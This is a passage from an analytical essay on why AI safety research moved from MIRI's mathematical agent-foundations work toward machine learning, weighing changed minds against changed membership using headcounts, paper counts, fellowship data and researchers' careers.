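| Changed minds | 80% × (30 − 10) = +16 | 20% × (90 − 90) = 0 | +16 |
| Changed membership | (20% − 80%) × 10 = −6 | (80% − 20%) × 90 = +54 | +48 |
| The two together | (20% − 80%) × (30 − 10) = −12 | 0 | −12 |

The last row is needed because the 16 points were calculated as if mathematicians still made up 80% of the field. By the end they make up only 20%, so their change of mind adds 4 points to the share. Depending on how you treat the 12-point difference, changed minds account for between 4 and 16 of the 52 points, and changed membership for between 36 and 48.

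"Changed minds" is a loose label, though, because it can include the effect of newcomers. Suppose the field grew from 100 people, 80 of them mathematicians, to 1,000 people, 200 of them mathematicians, while the number of mathematicians working on machine learning rose from 8 to 60. If the original 80 all stayed and none switched, 52 of the 120 newer mathematicians must be working on machine learning. The method would still attribute 16 points to changed minds, although nobody had changed theirs. It can also count a real change of mind as a change of membership, if a mathematician retrains and is reclassified as a machine learning researcher. Detecting either error requires tracking individuals.

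### What the counts show

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the best headcount, estimates that 604 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025. Three small groups, with just over 1% of the total between them, specialised in agent foundations: Dovetail with five people, CORAL with two and Orthogonal with one. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does other theoretical work, had four people. Organisations listed under interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, had about 120, and those that mainly test AI models had 100.

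These numbers are rough. The analyst looked at staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then made "an intuitive guess". Each organisation gets only one label, so a theorist at Google DeepMind isn't counted as one. Timaeus, which applies a difficult branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to neural networks, counts as an interpretability group.

The historical figures are less reliable, because the analysis assumes every organisation has always had as many staff as it has now. It implies there were about 50 safety researchers in 2015. A reader who was around at the time guessed there were at most 30, and the analyst agreed that 50 was too high.

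The figures are rough, but if there were 30 researchers in 2015, and all of them were mathematicians who later switched to machine learning, they would make up only 5% of the 604 estimated for 2025. Their share would be even smaller if the 2025 estimate is too low, as another reader suspected. So most of the people now doing machine learning safety research can't have abandoned an earlier career in mathematical safety research, because they weren't in the field in 2015.

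For *Whose Safety?*, a study of how safety research treats racial harm, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Agent foundations fell from 17.6% of the safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, and Silva concludes that it "almost disappeared". But safety papers grew from 0.5% to 6.4% of all accepted papers over the same period, while the conferences nearly tripled in size, so the percentages work out at about 6 agent foundations papers in 2020 and 8 in 2025. The share fell because the number of other safety papers grew more than fortyfold.

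There were only about 34 safety papers in 2020, so a couple more or fewer would have changed the earlier percentage a lot. Conferences are also a poor place to look for MIRI's kind of work. *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, a 2022 literature analysis, found that most research on the foundations of alignment appeared on the Alignment Forum, a website. It also found that comparatively few people produced most of this research and that it had little connection with more applied work.

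In the same analysis, the most prolific authors differed strongly from one topic to another, consistent with earlier work suggesting that the direction of research depends a good deal on who is doing it. You'd expect this if people mostly stay with their subjects and the field changes as new people arrive. However, comparing topics can't show how many authors moved between them.

Many of the new authors came from outside the established safety organisations. In 2019, known safety organisations or funders supported 5 of the 9 safety papers at three leading machine learning conferences. In 2026, they supported 150 of the 954 safety papers whose text was available at two of those conferences.

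Surveys also suggest that most researchers are fairly new. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, recruited mainly through one conference. They had worked in the area for an average of 4.4 years, so a typical respondent would have started in about 2021, after MIRI had given up its secret research. Only 32 of the 93 were primarily technical researchers. In *Expert Survey* (2025), most respondents specialized in machine learning and computer science, and the most common length of experience was five to ten years. But that survey was about technical priorities, so it naturally attracted technical people.

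Trainees are a guide to who will join the field next. MATS, a research fellowship in Berkeley and London, received 2,203 applications for its summer 2026 programme and made 126 offers. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026), 107 offers went to applicants interested in empirical research and 36 to applicants interested in theory. Applicants could choose both, so some of the 36 may have gone on to run experiments. The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* records that 52% of an earlier cohort's final presentations featured interpretability.

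Theory still appeals to about 31% of the applicants. Of those who chose it, 5.2% received an offer, compared with 6.4% of those who chose empirical research. But the empirical selection procedure favours a different kind of person from the one MIRI was looking for in 2013. MATS gives 50% of the marks for research skills, 35% for technical ability and 15% for soft skills. Within technical ability, machine learning engineering counts for 50%, software engineering 30% and mathematics 20%, so mathematics makes up 7% of the total score and machine learning 17.5%. For its autumn programme, however, MATS (2026) said it welcomed technical researchers without machine learning experience if they could show strong reasoning and research potential.

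This evidence is not enough to do the calculation for the real field, which requires knowing, at two dates, how many safety researchers had each kind of training and what proportion of each group worked on machine learning. The headcount records subjects but not training, *Expert Survey* records training but not what each person worked on, and the MATS figures record applicants' interests. There are no reliable figures for 2013. Still, changed membership very likely explains most of the shift in the field as a whole. There is much less evidence about whether the few people who were there at the start changed their minds.

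### Models, jobs and money

Some of the shift came from the arrival of capable models and had little to do with researchers' beliefs or training. Many current safety topics, such as how chatbots can be tricked into giving dangerous advice, need a capable model to study, and there wasn't one for most of the 2010s. Silva found that research on attacking models, training them to behave well and putting safeguards around them grew as companies released chat models. Work on robustness, defence, controlling capabilities and modelling threats rose from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025. Interpretability, which is also a machine learning topic, fell from 56% to 33%.

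The arrival of good models makes it harder to judge MIRI's early choice. A mathematician who began experimenting on language models in 2022 may have always thought experiments would be valuable once there were models worth studying. Switching then would be consistent with having made a sensible decision in 2013.

Laboratories and funders also created far more jobs for experimenters. In early 2024, MATS interviewed 31 senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts about the people the field needed. It described three types: "connectors", who link theory to experiments with original ideas; "iterators", who run experiments and learn quickly from the results; and "amplifiers", who manage and communicate. The safety teams at the largest AI companies most wanted experienced iterators with strong machine learning skills, because they had a long backlog of experiments. Small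 organisations also wanted iterators and had little need for another connector, since most had formed around one person's idea.

Funders of independent researchers preferred proposals in a few existing directions over "a profusion of speculative new agendas". This gave young mathematicians who needed a salary a good reason to learn machine learning, whatever they thought about the opacity of neural networks.

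One reader objected that asking existing organisations how many connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. An organisation built to run experiments will want people who run them, so the interviews show which jobs were available but can't show which research was most useful.

These outside causes work through the two parts of the split, so they don't form a third. A well-paid job at an AI company may bring in a machine learning researcher who had never thought about safety, or it may persuade a mathematician already in the field to switch to machine learning.

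### Where MIRI's researchers and critics went

Two of the people MIRI recruited after 2017 became prominent in machine learning safety. Buck Shlegeris helped found Redwood Research, which began in 2021 and now specialises in AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. Evan Hubinger went to Anthropic. MATS's *Summer 2026* mentions "Buck S" and "Evan", evidently the same two, among the mentors who propose language model experiments for its fellows.

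Shlegeris is better evidence than Hubinger against a pure skills explanation. Hubinger had already chosen to study trained systems while at MIRI, so his later career wasn't much of a change. Shlegeris came to MIRI as a software engineer with no stated experience of machine learning, but within a few years he was leading experiments on neural networks. If he could make that move, other people at MIRI with a similar background probably could have too. His reasons for moving are less clear. Deep learning was plainly succeeding by then, but MIRI had also just abandoned the research it had hired him for, so he would have needed new work anyway.

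Two other MIRI researchers, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, kept working on agent foundations theory until 2024, long after it was obvious how well deep learning worked. This roughly matches the skills explanation, since Shlegeris, an engineer, moved away from theory while Garrabrant, a mathematician, stayed. But Taylor's preference for theory doesn't fit, and these are only the few people whose later careers are visible.

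Paul Christiano's career fits the skills explanation badly, because he moved between theory, experiments and government without a change in training. A theorist by training who had worked with MIRI, he went to OpenAI, where he helped develop the method of training models on people's ratings. He later left to found ARC and returned to theory, and in 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. MATS named Christiano, Shlegeris and Hubinger as three of its four examples of the researchers it calls connectors. Working on MIRI's problems evidently didn't leave people unable to do machine learning.

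The three critics who met MIRI's leaders in 2013 all ended up close to machine learning:

- Jacob Steinhardt, already a machine learning student at the time, now has his own research group at Berkeley. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives it nine researchers.
- Dario Amodei left biophysics for machine learning, worked at Google and OpenAI, and co-founded Anthropic in 2021. He is now its chief executive. The same analysis puts Anthropic's technical safety staff at 40, which some readers thought too low. MIRI had ten technical researchers on that count when its entry ended in 2024.
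- Holden Karnofsky, whose background was in finance and charity evaluation, later joined Anthropic.

Only Steinhardt's career followed from the training he had in 2013. Amodei formed his opinion of MIRI first and then acquired the skills that opinion called for, as people do when strategy comes first. A determined researcher could change fields in those years, so MIRI's mathematicians could have left mathematics if they had wanted to. But Amodei's decision was easier because his new field offered excellent prospects and high salaries.

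### MIRI's turn to policy

In 2023 MIRI's own leaders concluded that the field was very unlikely to learn how to make superhuman AI safe in time. In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers that autumn, the median forecast put general AI nine years away. ChatGPT had meanwhile made politicians and the public much more willing to discuss the danger. MIRI's leaders therefore put policy and communications ahead of research, rather than turning to machine learning, and began to argue for an international agreement to stop the development of AI more capable than people.

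Yudkowsky and Soares went further and thought people shouldn't attempt the technical problem at their present level of intelligence. They wanted humanity to first find a way to make people more intelligent, for instance by running a human mind on a computer, and then let those people solve it.

A MIRI staff member published a dissent alongside the announcement, arguing that research was MIRI's "greater comparative advantage" in the medium to long term. The dissenter wanted MIRI to hire more people for experimental work and to use its experience of agent foundations to support regulation. A supporter of the change also wondered whether staff recruited for their technical knowledge would be good at policy.

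An institute that simply did what its staff were good at would probably have listened, so this is further evidence that by the 2020s MIRI's leaders followed their forecasts even when this made their colleagues' skills less useful. It is weaker evidence about 2013. Outreach had been much of MIRI's work before then, and Yudkowsky had a large readership, so for him communications was a return to something he knew well.

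The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up and championed the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in the time available. Senior staff considered changing the team's focus or making it an independent group that would raise its own money under MIRI's legal umbrella. They chose complete separation, and Garrabrant and others continued as independent researchers. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Demski wrote that the decision process had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, and that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and hadn't yet found funding.

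A reader of the announcement thought the separation was odd. If MIRI wanted the world to pause AI development, it presumably wanted people to use the extra time to solve the technical problem, so the reader asked why it wouldn't keep supporting the people working on it. A staff member replied that MIRI still sponsored some technical research and expected to sponsor more, but that its leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations "in particular". The staff member was still glad that the work existed. A lack of time can't be the whole reason for the separation, because a pause would have provided more. MIRI's leaders also seem to have lost some of their faith in the research itself.

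At the end of 2025, MIRI had about seven full-time communications staff, including Yudkowsky and Soares, and a separate team working on technical governance questions. That team had drafted an international agreement to halt the race to superintelligence and was studying how governments could monitor the chips used to train AI. For 2026, MIRI expected to spend about $8 million, including $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research. Most of the research money was for governance, and only a small amount of technical alignment work continued in house.

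The field's shift toward machine learning was partly a change in who was doing the research. When MIRI closed its agent foundations team, the mathematical share of safety research fell without any mathematician switching to neural networks, and the two people most responsible for the mathematics stopped leading technical research.

### Who does mathematical safety research in 2026

The closest successor to MIRI's old programme is probably Dovetail, a small agent foundations group with staff in several countries. In 2026 it offered ten-week fellowships in Britain at £30 an hour, funded by the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. All of its research is mathematical, and much of it concerns the models of the world that an agent needs to act well. The group starts, as MIRI did, by finding a formal definition for a vague idea, and then proves theorems about it.

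Dovetail (2026) asks applicants to be ready for graduate-level mathematics research but requires no other knowledge, because "no one is an expert in agent foundations". It accepts undergraduates who are good enough. New members need about six weeks to learn how the ideas relate to the research problems. Newcomers to MIRI's workshops also needed preparation.

Demski offers an agent foundations project through MATS on when people would be justified in trusting an AI system. He judges applicants roughly by "philosophical skill times mathematical skill". A brilliant mathematician with no philosophy might be acceptable but could have trouble telling which theorems are worth proving, while someone with the opposite strengths might struggle to produce a proof. In 2013 MIRI had hoped to keep the philosophy and the mathematics separate, but Demski seems to have learned from experience that one person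 needs to do both.

ARC also looks for strong mathematicians, but it has them study neural networks. A formal proof about a network would be certain and a computer could check it, but proofs about large networks are extremely hard to find. Researchers who study a network's internals by hand can often explain what they see, but only informally and in ways that are open to doubt. ARC wants something in between, which it calls a formal heuristic argument, that a computer could check but new evidence could still overturn. Such an argument might explain why a network does well on its training data, and researchers could then flag inputs that make the network behave unusually.

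In its 2023 call for researchers, ARC said its work had begun to run into concrete problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and that it was therefore keen to hire people from those subjects, including people who had never worked on AI safety. The problems came before the mathematicians, as the strategy explanation predicts. The tractability explanation fits even better, since trained networks had finally provided some problems precise enough for mathematicians. However, Christiano, who led the work, was a theorist, and a group led by experimenters might have met different problems.

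ARC also shows that "mathematics" and "machine learning" aren't really alternatives. In the invented example at the start, it's not obvious whether an ARC researcher would count as a mathematician who had switched to machine learning. By contrast, none of Dovetail's work involves machine learning as such, although the group expects its theorems to apply to machine learning systems, much as MIRI did in 2015.
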